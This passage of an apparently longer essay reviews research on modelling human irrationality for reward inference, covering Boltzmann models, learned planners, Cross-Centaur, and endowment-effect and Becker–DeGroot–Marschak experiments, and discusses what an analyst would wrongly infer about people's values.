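Habits matter even more when the observer is trying to infer which route is better. If she starts with even odds, the ordinary Boltzmann model multiplies the odds in favour of A by 2.7 for each day the commuter takes it. The odds reach 55 to 1 after four days and nearly 500 million to 1 after twenty. But if the commuter is following a habit, those twenty days mostly reflect a single choice, and the odds should never go above 2.7 to 1. If that choice was a mistake, an observer who treats each day as an independent decision will become extremely confident in the wrong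 answer.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested their policy model on Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. They used Carroll and colleagues' recordings of pairs of people playing in three kitchens, for about three minutes at a time. At each step, the models predicted a player's next action. In all three kitchens, the Boltzmann model did no better than random guessing. The policy model needed no human data in advance, only the game's reward and the player's actions so far, and it predicted almost as well as a model trained on recordings of other people in the same kitchen.

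The Boltzmann model's result sounds worse than it is, because Laidlaw and Dragan did not choose β to fit the recordings. At β = 0 the model guesses randomly, so with the best-fitting β its prediction loss could be no worse than chance and would probably be better. They set β to 10 because simulated players with more randomness earned almost nothing. This choice is reasonable, since real players do deliver soup. It also points to a weakness of treating errors as independent, since a model with enough errors to account for people's odd moves may no longer be able to finish the task.

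The other reason is that people mostly stood still, doing nothing in the majority of the game's six to seven steps per second. A version of the policy model with no information about the reward seemed very accurate, largely because it learned to predict inaction. When Laidlaw and Dragan removed these steps from the comparison, that version did badly and the Boltzmann model improved, but the full policy model was still better than both. So people do seem to repeat their mistakes, though some of the Boltzmann model's errors arose because the game moves faster than people press keys.

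### Did the players have a reason to care about the score?

Reddy and colleagues mention no payment linked to the score in Lunar Lander, and Laidlaw and Dragan don't report what the people in the Overcooked recordings earned. Payment varies in other Overcooked experiments. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) reports paying 73 people $11 each to play six games with AI partners, and mentions no bonus for playing well. In *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023), the researchers paid 130 students 50 yuan each, plus 5 yuan for every kitchen in which they reached a target.

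The bonus comes closer to Smith's saliency condition, but it also changes the reward. The soup that reaches the target earns the student 5 yuan, and later soups earn nothing. If the student relaxes after that, a researcher who treats the score as the student's reward will record a mistake the student didn't make. With a flat fee, a crash is as hard to interpret as a strange answer in the delivery studies, because the player may enjoy spinning the lander.

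Economists have also studied paid sequences of decisions. Houser and Winter (2004), in *How Do Behavioral Assumptions Affect Structural Inference?*, used a paid search task that fixed all of the participants' preferences except their rate of time preference, which is how much they discount later rewards. They estimated these discount rates twice, first assuming that everyone followed the optimal rule with accurate expectations, and then allowing different people to follow different rules.

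Houser and Winter found that some sophisticated rules of thumb fitted people's decisions significantly better than the optimal rule did. Yet the assumption that people followed the optimal rule did not distort their estimate of how discount rates varied across the group. This is encouraging, because a wrong model of rationality did little harm. However, the discount rates were people's own, not set by the experimenters, so no one knew the true ones. The estimates based on the optimal rule and on the rules of thumb could agree and still both be wrong. Errors about individuals could also cancel out in the group's distribution.

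### When does a small error in the model matter?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether the error in a rationality model limits, in general, the error in the reward inferred with it. They measure the model's error by how much worse it predicts behaviour than a perfect model would when both are given the reward (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). A forward test measures this same error.

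Without further assumptions, it doesn't. Their example amounts to a person setting a slider anywhere between 0 and 1. She prefers low settings if a hidden number θ is near 0 and high settings if it is near 1. The analyst assumes that she follows the Boltzmann model, and she nearly does. But if θ is below 0.001, she is also strongly drawn to a region around 1. This region is so tiny that she hardly ever chooses a setting there, so the analyst's model predicts her behaviour almost perfectly.

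Suppose the analyst sees a single choice, and it is in that region. He infers that θ is close to 1 when it is actually close to 0, which is nearly the largest possible error. Hong and colleagues prove that a similar example exists for any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of observations.

They don't think this is likely to happen in practice, because the person's quirk has to be exactly where the analyst happens to look. They also prove a more hopeful result. It requires a condition called strong log-concavity, which roughly means that as a reward increases, an action that has become less attractive doesn't become attractive again. The strength of this condition is a number c, and

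average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × extra prediction loss

The size of c depends on how clearly behaviour distinguishes between possible rewards. Suppose a person chooses between two payments under the Boltzmann model, with β at 0.5 per dollar, and the model's extra loss is 0.01, so it typically gives the person's choice about 1% less probability than a perfect model would (for example, 72.3% instead of 73%). If the analyst knows that the payments differ by at most $2, then 2/c is about 41 and his typical error is at most 64 cents. If they could differ by as much as $9.19, a gap at which the person picks the larger payment 99% of the time, then 2/c is about 808. The same prediction loss then allows an error of up to $2.84, so the guarantee is weakest for people who choose very consistently.

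The condition also fails in some simple tasks. Hong and colleagues give an example on a 3-by-3 grid in which moving up is best when a certain reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. Someone who sees the demonstrator move up can't tell which of the two ranges the reward is in.

Hong and colleagues also collected Lunar Lander games from ten people. They thank members of their own laboratory and the wider Berkeley AI group for providing demonstrations, and mention no payment. The analyst had to infer where the landing pad was. Like Reddy's participants, these players failed to allow for gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways.

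The researchers pooled the games, trained a computer model to imitate them, and treated this imitation as the true human. They then gave the analyst a series of rationality models that blended the imitation with a nearly optimal pilot. The more the blend resembled the imitation, the more accurately the analyst located the pad. A small error in the rationality model never produced a huge error in the inferred location.

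This is reassuring about the slider example, but the test was fairly easy. Each improved model was the previous one with more of the right answer mixed in, which researchers developing a new theory of human error can't do. Their theory might predict better in most situations but worse in the few that matter for the reward. Pooling ten people into one imitation also blurs the individual habits that Laidlaw and Dragan found important.

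### Learning the mistakes where the reward is known

Suppose a graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who doesn't know that people underestimate how long things take might conclude that she likes writing late at night. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, use this example to explain why assuming the wrong bias is dangerous. They tried to learn the bias from data instead, using tasks in which the reward is known:

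1. Collect the demonstrator's behaviour on many tasks with known rewards.
2. Train a neural network to act as the demonstrator's planner. It takes a map and a reward as input, and its output should match what the demonstrator did.
3. Freeze the network, so that it no longer changes.
4. For a task with an unknown reward, try different rewards as input and adjust them until the network's output matches the demonstrator's behaviour on that task.

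If the rewards in the first step are right, this method avoids the impossibility result, because a planner that tries to minimise reward would not fit the training data. But it also assumes that the demonstrator plans in the same way when the reward is known and when it isn't. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption. They think it is reasonable for variations of one task, but expect people to have different biases in different tasks because they learn shortcuts for each.

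Shah and colleagues simulated all of their demonstrators. Each moved around 14-by-14 maps in which seven squares had rewards or penalties, and sometimes slipped sideways. The "naive" demonstrator didn't foresee that it would give in to a small reward on the way to a larger one. The "sophisticated" one expected to be tempted and took a longer route to avoid it. The myopic one saw only nearby rewards. The overconfident one underestimated the chance of slipping, and the underconfident one overestimated it. Shah and colleagues also made a version of each that chose its moves with Boltzmann randomness.

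To score an inferred reward, they calculated the best behaviour under it and measured what percentage of the maximum true reward this behaviour earned. The table compares the method above with a network trained on the assumption that the demonstrator follows the Boltzmann model.

| Demonstrator's bias | No randomness: Boltzmann assumed | No randomness: planner learned | Randomness: Boltzmann assumed | Randomness: planner learned |
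|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9% | 86.9% | 90.7% | 91.4% |
| Naive | 74.4% | 91.1% | 77.3% | 98.5% |
| Sophisticated | 77.1% | 91.8% | 74.5% | 98.8% |
| Myopic | 77.0% | 81.0% | 90.8% | 95.6% |
| Overconfident | 70.7% | 82.1% | 84.1% | 79.2% |
| Underconfident | 74.7% | 86.7% | 91.3% | 91.2% |

Learning the planner helped most with the two demonstrators who faced temptation, and hurt noticeably only with the overconfident demonstrator who also made random errors. On average, learning the planner earned 89.5%, compared with 79.7% for assuming the Boltzmann model.

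A neural network is only an approximate planner. Shah and colleagues also tried an exact planner that assumes the demonstrator is perfectly rational. For demonstrators without randomness, it beat the learned planner every time, earning 87.5% with the myopic one and at least 96% with all the others. So these biases reduced performance less than the network's inaccuracy did, though a better network than the one they used in 2019 would presumably lose less. However, the exact planner earned under 9% when the demonstrator was unbiased but made random errors, because it could only interpret an error as something the demonstrator wanted.

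A second method did almost as well without known rewards. It began with a network trained to imitate a perfectly rational agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrator. It averaged 86.4%, three points less than the method with known rewards. Without the initial training on a rational agent, its average fell to 2.6%. Assuming that people are roughly rational can therefore provide much of the benefit of knowing their rewards, at least when the assumption is true, as it was for most of these demonstrators.

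When Shah and colleagues moved the walls on the maps, the version that earned 2.6% correctly predicted 72.4% of the unbiased demonstrator's moves, more than any other method. The method with known rewards predicted 62.0%. The exact planner predicted only 25.7%, but it correctly inferred where the demonstrator was trying to go, and its inferred rewards earned 98.1%. Predicting moves is hard partly because several are often equally good, but the exact planner's results are still a problem for Laidlaw and Dragan's argument that a model which can't explain behaviour under a known reward can't recover an unknown one.

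The method as it stands would be difficult to use on a person. Each simulated demonstrator provided its plan for every square of 7,000 maps with known rewards and 1,000 with unknown rewards. Reddy's participants each played 45 games without help.

### Why a biased demonstrator can reveal more

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) show in *Human irrationality* that a biased demonstrator is often more informative than a perfectly rational one. A perfectly rational person who takes $10 over $5 would also take $10 over $9, so her choices don't reveal how much better the first option is. A person who follows the Boltzmann model will choose the smaller amount more often when it is $9 than when it is $5, so her mistakes contain information about the size of the difference.

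Shortsightedness can help reveal preferences in a similar way. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver in traffic with four possible sets of preferences, which differ in how much she cares about speed. If she plans seven steps ahead, she merges between two other cars whatever her preferences are. If she plans only three steps ahead and cares enough about speed, she tries to overtake by driving off the road. Watching the far-sighted driver left all four possibilities almost equally likely, while watching the shortsighted one narrowed them down to about two.

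In a set of small, randomly generated tasks, seven of the eight kinds of bias tested could make behaviour more informative than perfect rationality. The comparison used the best of several strengths of each bias, so it shows that some amount of each of the seven can help, but not that the amount real people have does.

The observer only gets this benefit if she knows about the bias. When Chan and colleagues' observer wrongly assumed the Boltzmann model, she often ended up with worse beliefs about the reward than if she had ignored the behaviour. For example, if a shortsighted walker heads for a small reward because she hasn't noticed a larger one further away, the observer takes this as evidence that the small reward is almost as good as the large one. An observer who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still often did much better than one who assumed the Boltzmann model.

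These results look worse for the Boltzmann model than those of Shah and colleagues, where rewards inferred with that model still led to behaviour that earned more than 70% of the available reward. Much of the difference may come from the scoring. Chan and colleagues penalise an observer heavily for being confident and wrong, while Shah and colleagues measure only whether the inferred reward leads to good behaviour. A robot that exaggerates the value of one square may still go to the right one, but false confidence is a serious fault if the robot has to decide whether to ask its owner before acting.

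Chan and colleagues say they use simulations because they can't choose which biases a person has and don't know a real person's true reward. Induced values largely solve the second problem. An experimenter could partly solve the first by designing the game to produce a bias, for instance by showing players only the three nearest squares, which forces them to be shortsighted.

### Following one person from task to task

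Most collections of experimental data can't be used to test whether a rationality model fitted to someone in one paid task still describes her in another, because each participant did only one task. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur, a language model they published in 2025, on individual decisions from a wide range of psychology experiments. It often predicts people's choices better than models designed for the particular task. But each participant in its training data also did only one task, so it learned how people in general behave.

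In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) collected linked data from 601 people. The study had twelve tasks of four types, and each participant did three tasks from each of two assigned types. In bandit tasks, people learn from experience which option pays best. In trade-off tasks, they make choices about risk or delay. In structure tasks, they sort or estimate things, and social tasks involve sharing and cooperation. Participants received £5 plus a performance bonus. They typically took 36 minutes, and the average wage was about £8.19 an hour. At that pace the £5 alone comes to £8.33 an hour, so if the average includes the bonus, the bonus can't have been large.

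Asano and colleagues trained a language model, Cross-Centaur, to predict a person's choices in one task after reading a record of what she did in another. They then tested it on new people, giving it the person's own earlier record, someone else's record from the same earlier task, or no record. The table shows their results, converted into the probability that the model typically gave to the person's actual choice.

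| Type of task predicted | Person's own record | Somebody else's record | No record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 46.1% | 45.0% | 44.5% |
| Trade-off | 45.4% | 42.4% | 41.1% |
| Structure | 45.8% | 45.6% | 44.8% |
| Social | 34.5% | 32.7% | 32.5% |

Predictions for every type of task were better with the person's own record from other tasks than with somebody else's, so some of how people play carries over between tasks. But the gain was only three percentage points for trade-off tasks and less than two for the others. These figures may understate how much carries over, because the model's input also included the person's previous choices in the task it was predicting. After a few rounds, those choices gave direct evidence of how she was playing, which made her record from other tasks less useful.

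It isn't clear that what carries over is what IRL needs. The gain was largest for choices about risk and delay, where people differ in what they want as well as in how well they choose, and smallest in structure tasks, where the answers depend less on taste. Someone who gambles in two card games may like risk. That is a stable preference that the payments didn't remove, and finding it in both games is little evidence about whether she makes the same mistakes in both.

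Earlier records also seem to be more useful when they come from similar tasks, at least for trade-offs. Asano and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict people's behavioural tendencies, such as their taste for risk, from Cross-Centaur's internal activity. For trade-off tasks, accuracy was 74.9% when the earlier record came from another trade-off task and 47.7% when it came from a different type of task. The other types did not show such a large gap, and for structure tasks a record from a different type was more useful.

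Researchers who want to use a fitted model in a new setting usually have no training data from it. Asano and colleagues tested how well Cross-Centaur predicts choices in this situation by leaving whole tasks out of the training. It still did better than their retrained version of Centaur in nine of the twelve tasks, though mostly by tiny margins, and worse in the other three. They acknowledge that the gains were smaller than for tasks included in the training.

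Cross-Centaur predicts choices but doesn't infer rewards, so it tests the same-planner assumption only in the forward direction. For an inverse test, an experimenter could fit a planner to a participant's choices in one paid task, use that planner to infer rewards from the participant's choices in a second, and compare the inferred rewards with the assigned ones.

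## Tokens and mugs: the same market with assigned values and with own values

Cross-Centaur followed people from one paid task to another. Carry-over is a bigger step, from things people value because an experimenter pays for them to things they value for themselves. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) tested both kinds of things in one session in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*. Students traded tokens with assigned cash values, then coffee mugs and pens, under almost identical rules. Vernon Smith encouraged the researchers to run the experiments.

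In the first experiment, 44 Cornell students took part in three token markets. In each market, half of them owned a token and half could buy one. Each student's form stated her redemption value for a token, which ranged from $0.25 to $8.75, and she marked whether she would trade at each price on a list. The experimenters then announced the price at which supply met demand. Students got new values for each market and alternated between the roles of buyer and seller.

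Immediately afterwards, the experimenters gave every other student a mug that sold for $6 at the university bookstore. Owners could sell their mugs, and the others could buy one with their own money, by filling in nearly the same form, which this time gave no value for the object. The class went through four mug markets and then four pen markets, in which the students who hadn't been given mugs owned the pens. Only one market for each object would count, and the experimenters chose it at the end, so any decision could lead to a real trade.

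### Why half the mugs should change hands

With tokens, the researchers could check each student's choices against the value on her form. They had no record of what a mug was worth to each student, but they could run a different test because they had handed out the mugs more or less at random.

If the market works, the 22 mugs should end up with the 22 students, out of 44, who like them most. About 11 of those students already have a mug because of where they sat. The other 11 mugs belong to students who like them less, and who should sell them to the 11 students who like them more but don't have one. So theory predicts about 11 trades. The exact number depends on the luck of the seating, but if owning a mug doesn't change how much a person values it, it should be between 8 and 14 about 97% of the time. The median selling price should also be close to the median buying price, since owners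 and non-owners are the same sort of people.

Random mistakes of the Boltzmann kind don't change the prediction. If a mug is worth v to someone and the price is p, then

P(buys, if she has no mug) = logistic(β(v − p))

P(sells, if she has one) = logistic(β(p − v))

These always add up to 1, whatever v and β are. So at any price, the share of non-owners willing to buy and the share of owners willing to sell should add up to about 100%. At the price where the two shares are equal, each is 50%, and half the mugs change hands. A class of very careless students would still make about 11 trades, although the mugs would often go to the wrong people.

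### Tokens traded and mugs mostly didn't

| Object | Expected trades per market | Actual trades | Median buying price | Median selling price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 11 | 12, 11, 10 | same as selling price | same as buying price |
| Mugs | 11 | 4, 1, 2, 2 | $2.75, then $2.25 | $5.25 |
| Pens | 11 | 4, 5, 4, 5 | $0.75 | $1.75 to $2.50 |

The token markets went almost exactly as predicted, and all three prices matched the theory to the cent. In the mug markets, students made a total of 9 trades instead of the predicted 44. The busiest mug market had only 4 trades, and the chance that luck in the seating would produce so few is less than one in 30,000. In that market, about 18% of owners sold and 18% of non-owners bought, so the two shares added up to roughly 36% instead of the predicted 100%.

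Kahneman and colleagues attribute the missing trades to the endowment effect, in which people value a thing more once they own it. They explain this effect by loss aversion, the tendency for a loss to weigh more than a gain of the same size. An owner sees selling the mug as a loss, while a buyer sees getting it as a gain. Economists call the difference between the owner's minimum price and the buyer's maximum price the gap between willingness to accept and willingness to pay.

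The result held up in other classes. Over the first four experiments, token trades came to 91% of the expected number, and trades in mugs, pens and binoculars to 31%. Weak incentives are a poor explanation for the gap, since the incentives were stronger for the goods. In the Cornell token markets, the experimenters paid only three buyers and three sellers each time, and in two later experiments they paid nobody for the tokens. Those unpaid markets don't meet Smith's saliency condition, yet students still traded nearly as many tokens as expected.

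Some early readers suspected that students were overstating or understating their values to influence the price. The researchers therefore told 59 students at Simon Fraser University that a random draw would set the price and that their answers could not affect it. The students made 13 of 14 expected trades in one token market and 16 of 17 in another. In the mug market, they made 6 trades when 14.5 were expected. The median selling price for a mug was $5.75, and the median buying price was $2.25.

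### What an analyst would infer about one student

Each student kept the same role in all the mug markets, so no student was both a buyer and a seller. But suppose a student matched the median in both roles. Without a mug, she would buy one at $2.25 but not at $2.75. If she had a mug, she would sell it at $5.25 but not at $4.75.

An analyst who assumes that a participant trades whenever it benefits her will conclude that a mug is worth about $2.50 to her if he sees her only as a buyer, and about $5 if he sees her only as a seller. At a price of $4, she refuses to trade in either role, so he infers that the mug is worth less than $4 to her if she is a buyer and more than $4 if she is a seller. Watching her for longer in the same role would only make him more confident in his first estimate.

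He would have had no warning from the token markets, where his model would have passed both the forward test and the inverse test with the same students minutes earlier. Suppose he was unusually careful and added a parameter k for how many times more a thing is worth to its owner than to a buyer. He would have estimated k as 1 from the token data, but for the mugs it was about 2.3. Having that estimate is worse than having none, because he would have good laboratory evidence for a number that is wrong for mugs.

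He also can't fix the problem by using 2.3 from now on, because the ratio of median prices in the paper's other experiments ranged from 1.7 for some cardboard binoculars to 6 for pens. In a class of 74 students trading mugs, it fell from 3.8 in the first market to 1.8 in the last. Kahneman and colleagues say that the gap did not change systematically with repetition. That is fair for their experiments as a whole, but this class does seem to have been learning something.

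Ownership can even reverse the order of someone's preferences. Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment that Knetsch published in 1989, in which one class received mugs and could swap them for Swiss chocolate, a second received chocolate and could swap it for mugs, and a third chose between the two. The share who ended up with a mug was 89% in the first class, 10% in the second and 56% in the third. Under the Boltzmann model, β times the difference in value between a mug and chocolate is 2.1 for the first class and −2.2 for the second. The classes may have differed a little in taste, but hardly by that much. The auction models often got the size of people's values wrong but still ranked high values above low ones, whereas here an analyst would get even the order wrong for one of the classes.

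### What the tokens leave out

Kahneman and colleagues expected people to trade tokens without reluctance, because a token is much like a bill, and someone who swaps a $5 bill for $6 has no sense of having lost the bill. A mug and a sum of money are harder to compare, so the gain from a trade doesn't simply cancel the loss. They also expected no reluctance from people who hold goods only to resell them, such as shopkeepers. They conclude that their results support the economist Ronald Heiner's conjecture that findings from induced-value experiments may not generalise to all markets.

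A simpler difference between the markets would matter even if loss aversion played no part. A student with a token worth $5 only has to compare two numbers on a page, whereas a student with a mug must first work out what it is worth to her. The token markets are a good test of whether people understand the form and want money, but they don't involve forming a value, a step that an analyst who studies people's own values can't leave out.

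In another experiment, the researchers added a group of "choosers", who had no mug and decided at each price whether to receive a mug or the money. Sellers and choosers both went home with either a mug or money, but the median value was $7.12 for sellers, $3.12 for choosers and $2.87 for buyers. So most of the gap between sellers and buyers came from owners' reluctance to give up their mugs. Wealth can't explain this reluctance, since sellers were no richer than choosers. It is unclear whether an owner's higher price is part of what she wants or a mistake about what she wants.

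Kahneman and colleagues consider the sellers' extra $4 a genuine preference and reject the idea that experience would eliminate it. Someone else could consider it a bias that the owner would get over by the next morning. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the $4 can go into the reward function or into the planner, and the behaviour is the same either way. But the choice matters to an agent acting on the owner's behalf. If a stranger offers $5 for her mug, the agent should refuse if it puts the $4 in her reward function and accept if it treats the $4 as a bias.

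### Training that made the gap disappear

In *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap, the "endowment effect," subject misconceptions* (2005), the economists Plott and Zeiler proposed that participants misunderstand how experimenters ask for prices. Their experiment used a version of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure. An owner states the lowest price she would accept, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the drawn price is at least as high as hers, she sells at the drawn price.

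Her best answer is exactly what the mug is worth to her. Suppose it is worth $4 and she asks for $6, as she might when haggling. If the experimenter draws $5, she keeps a $4 mug when she could have had $5. A buyer who bids low out of habit can lose in the same way. If both sides haggle, they produce a gap between selling and buying prices even though owning the mug hasn't changed its value to anyone.

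To prevent such misunderstandings, Plott and Zeiler combined all the controls that other experimenters had tried separately or in different combinations. They kept answers anonymous, trained participants in the procedure and gave them paid practice before asking about the mug. They found no gap between buying and selling prices for mugs, and concluded that earlier gaps were not good evidence of loss aversion. Because they used the controls together, the result doesn't show which of them closed the gap.

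The obvious reply is that Kahneman and colleagues had already dealt with this. Their students filled in the token forms correctly, and a misunderstanding of the form should have affected tokens too. This is a good argument, but it has a hole. A token owner has the right answer printed in front of her, whereas a mug owner may only feel that her mug is worth something like $3 to $6. Haggling habits could easily push her to the top of that range, and push a buyer to the bottom, without making either of them misprice a token. (Some people do misprice objects with a stated cash value, so even the printed answer is not always enough.)

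### The practice lotteries

Plott and Zeiler's participants practised by stating prices for lottery tickets that paid small amounts of money. Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) pointed out that the unpublished data from these rounds contained a significant and persistent gap. When they repeated the experiment, they again found a gap for lotteries but none for mugs.

This counts against the view that good training removes the gap in general. A lottery ticket falls between a token and a mug, because the experimenter sets the prizes and the odds but not the participant's taste for risk. This is also a problem for induced-value research, because many of the paid tasks researchers use to test rationality models, including sealed-bid auctions, involve this kind of chance.

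Plott and Zeiler (2010) reply in *Endowment Effect Theory, Subject Misconceptions and Enhancement Effect Theory* that they never claimed to have removed all gaps, though they concede that two sentences of their 2005 abstract might mislead a reader who saw nothing else. The lotteries were practice for the mug question, and participants had no practice before the lotteries. Plott and Zeiler also argue that the lottery prices reflect confusion about chance.

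Their most interesting evidence suggests that people's beliefs depend on whether they are buying or selling. In the data from Isoni and colleagues, 7.3% of selling prices for the larger lotteries were at or above the top prize, and only 1.8% were at or below the bottom one. For buying prices, the figures were 3.8% and 14%. It is as if some sellers felt sure of winning the top prize and some buyers felt sure of getting the bottom one.

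A shift in beliefs could produce a gap between selling and buying prices without loss aversion. One of the lotteries paid £3.50 or £1.50 with equal chances, averaging £2.50. Someone who cares only about the average will ask for £2.90 as a seller if she believes the higher prize has a 70% chance, and will offer £2.10 as a buyer if she believes it has a 30% chance. An analyst should then correct his assumptions about her beliefs and leave her reward function alone, much as Reddy and colleagues did with their Lunar Lander players.

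But the evidence for this is weak. More than 80% of the buying prices and 90% of the selling prices were between the two prizes, where beliefs can't be separated from taste for risk. A seller who asks for the top prize might also be haggling, or be extremely averse to losing the ticket. Plott and Zeiler call this part of their analysis tentative and say loss aversion might fit some of the data.

Isoni and colleagues suggested that the mug gap disappeared because participants received a cash fee at the start. People may spend money they have just been given more freely than their own, so buyers would offer more, which would close the gap without correcting any misunderstanding. Plott and Zeiler answer that the way to test this is to add a fee to the original 1990 procedure and see whether the gap goes away.

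One of the 1990 experiments comes fairly close to that test. Students bargained in pairs over a ticket that was worth $3 to its owner and $5 to the other student, and then over a chocolate bar that belonged to the other student. The ticket owners, who were the potential buyers of the chocolate, gained an average of $3.90 from the tickets, while the chocolate owners gained only $0.76. But only 7 of the 35 pairs traded the chocolate, when 17.5 trades would be expected. So a little unexpected cash did not remove the reluctance to trade, at least in people without training.

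### Does the token model carry over to mugs?

If Plott and Zeiler are right about mugs, a model that works for tokens also works for people's own values once they understand what the experimenter is asking. Researchers could then make the model carry over by training people before asking them to state their values. This would help much less with ordinary behaviour, because nobody trains a homeowner before she decides on an asking price. An analyst who applied the token model to her price would still get her value wrong, and would need a separate model of how untrained people misunderstand pricing.

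Closing the gap also shows only that buyers and sellers agree. Unlike a token, a mug has no assigned value to check their prices against, so they could agree on a price that is wrong for both. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, raise a related worry that people in repeated markets may adjust their values towards the prices they have seen. Training raised a similar worry in the delivery-driver studies.

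If Kahneman and colleagues are right, own values come from a different process, in which how much a person values a thing depends on whether they already have it. Researchers would have to study that process with goods people actually want, because tokens don't trigger it. They can measure how much ownership raises prices by giving out goods at random, even if they don't know anyone's true value, but this doesn't show whether the buyer's price or the seller's better reflects what a person wants.

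The later evidence leans somewhat towards this second view. Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, followed Plott and Zeiler's procedures, including the training and paid practice, and still found a gap for mugs. They found it even among people who never made a dominated choice in the lottery rounds, meaning one that was worse than another available choice however the lottery turned out. This is the most direct evidence against carry-over in the dispute, because these people had shown they could use the procedure sensibly when the payoffs were in cash. Still, two experiments with similar procedures had found no gap for mugs, and it isn't clear why this one differed. List (2020), in *Experimental tests of the endowment effect and the Coase theorem*, reviews the literature that followed the 1990 paper and finds evidence both for and against its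 conclusions.

The answer may also depend on the good. In a 1994 experiment reported in *Resolving Differences in Willingness to Pay and Willingness To Accept*, Shogren, Shin and colleagues found that buying and selling prices converged for candy bars and mugs but not for a reduction in health risk, even after repeated markets and full information. They attribute the difference to substitutes. Someone who sells a mug can buy another like it, which limits how much she should demand, but she can't easily replace lost protection against illness. If they are right, a model tested on tokens could be adequate for goods with close substitutes but badly wrong about how much people value their health.

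## Mispricing things whose cash value is stated

The students in the token markets had the value of a token printed on their forms, and they traded almost exactly as they should have. The forms asked only whether they would trade at each price on a list. People often do much worse when asked to name a price themselves, even for an object with its cash value written on it.

### A card worth two dollars

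In 2014 Timothy Cason and Charles Plott published a simple test of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure. *Game form recognition in preference elicitation, cognitive abilities and cognitive load* (Drichoutis and Nayga, 2020) describes how it worked. Students in introductory classes each got a card that the experimenters would redeem for $2. Each student wrote down her offer price for selling the card back, then removed tape to reveal a randomly drawn price. As in Plott and Zeiler's mug experiment, she sold at the drawn price if it was at least as high as her offer. Otherwise she redeemed the card for $2.

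The table shows what she would earn from three possible offers.

| Price drawn | She offers $1 | She offers $2 | She offers $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| $1.50 | $1.50 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| $2.50 | $2.50 | $2.50 | $2.00 |
| $3.50 | $3.50 | $3.50 | $3.50 |

Asking for $3 can only lose her a good sale, as with the overpriced mug. Asking for $1 makes a difference only if the price falls between $1 and $2, and then she sells a $2 card for less than $2. So no offer earns more than an offer of $2, whatever she believes about the odds and however she feels about risk.

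Only 16.7% of the students made an offer within five cents of $2, rising to 31.1% when they repeated the task. Practice evidently helped, but more than two-thirds still got it wrong. Other students did worse. In *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects*, a replication by Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019), the share was 7.9% the first time and 13.5% the second. In Drichoutis and Nayga's version in Athens, which used a card worth €5, the shares were 7.6% and 16.7%.

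### Did they think it was a different auction?

Cason and Plott argued that the mistakes were partly systematic. Many students seemed to believe that a successful seller would receive her own offer, as in a first-price auction, instead of the drawn price. Under that rule she should ask for more than $2, for the same reason that a bidder in a first-price auction should bid less than her value.

How much more depends on the range of prices. Suppose the drawn price is equally likely to be anything from zero to some top price. An offer of b then sells with probability proportional to (top price − b), and a sale gains her b − value. The product of the two is largest halfway between the card's value and the top price:

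best offer under the first-price rule = (value + top price) / 2

Some students described what the experimenters should pay them in ways that fitted this reading, although Cason and Plott accepted that other misunderstandings were possible. The formula also predicts that people will ask for more when the top price is higher, even though the top price should make no difference to someone who understands the real procedure. *The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak Mechanism is not Generally Incentive-Compatible in Practice* reports that the top price does tend to affect people's stated selling prices. But this might also happen because people take the range of prices as a hint about what is reasonable to ask.

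Later tests have given the first-price explanation only limited support. Bull and colleagues reasoned that students who mistake the procedure for a first-price auction should do well in a real one. They gave students both tasks together and warned them that the tasks were different, but the students still treated them as the same. Bull and colleagues conclude that the misreading that explains offers in the original procedure can't also explain choices in closely related ones.

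In the Athens experiment, prices ran up to €8, so the best offer for the €5 card was €5 under the real procedure and €6.50 under the first-price rule. Drichoutis and Nayga also had the 269 students remember either one letter or six while they chose. Under the real procedure, 15.2% of offers from students with one letter to remember were close to €5, and only 2.3% were close to €6.50. Drichoutis and Nayga take this as evidence against the first-price explanation, but it is weaker than it seems because students who faced the first-price rule also seldom offered about €6.50.

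Drichoutis and Nayga also fitted two Boltzmann models to the 272 offers made under the real procedure. One assumed that students understood the procedure, and the other that they mistook it for a first-price auction. The first model fitted better, but the offers were only about 2.3 times as likely under it as under the second. In the first model, β was 1.2 per euro for students with one letter to remember and 0.06 for those with six, which Drichoutis and Nayga could not distinguish from picking offers at random.

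The mistakes also cost very little. In Athens, offering b instead of €5 cost a student (b − 5)²/16 euros on average, which is 14 cents for an offer of €6.50. The experimenters paid for only one of the sixteen tasks each student did, so the expected loss from one such offer was less than a cent. Harrison's complaint about auction experiments applies here too, even though the procedure has a perfect answer.

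### What an analyst would make of the offers

Suppose a student in Athens offers to sell her card for €6.50, and an analyst sees the offer but not the value printed on the card. If he assumes she understands the procedure, he infers that the card is worth €6.50 to her. If he assumes she took it for a first-price auction, he infers €5. If she was choosing at random, he can't infer anything from the offer. An offer of €5 is just as ambiguous, because the card would be worth €5 to someone who understood the procedure and €2 to someone who misread it.

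If many owners asked for more than the value printed on their cards, an economist who didn't know that value might conclude that people become attached to their cards, as in the endowment effect. Cason and Plott argue more broadly that economists can make this mistake whenever they read prices as preferences. The mistake is visible with a card because the asking price can be compared with the printed value, but a mug has no printed value to compare.

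### Lotteries with the risk taken out

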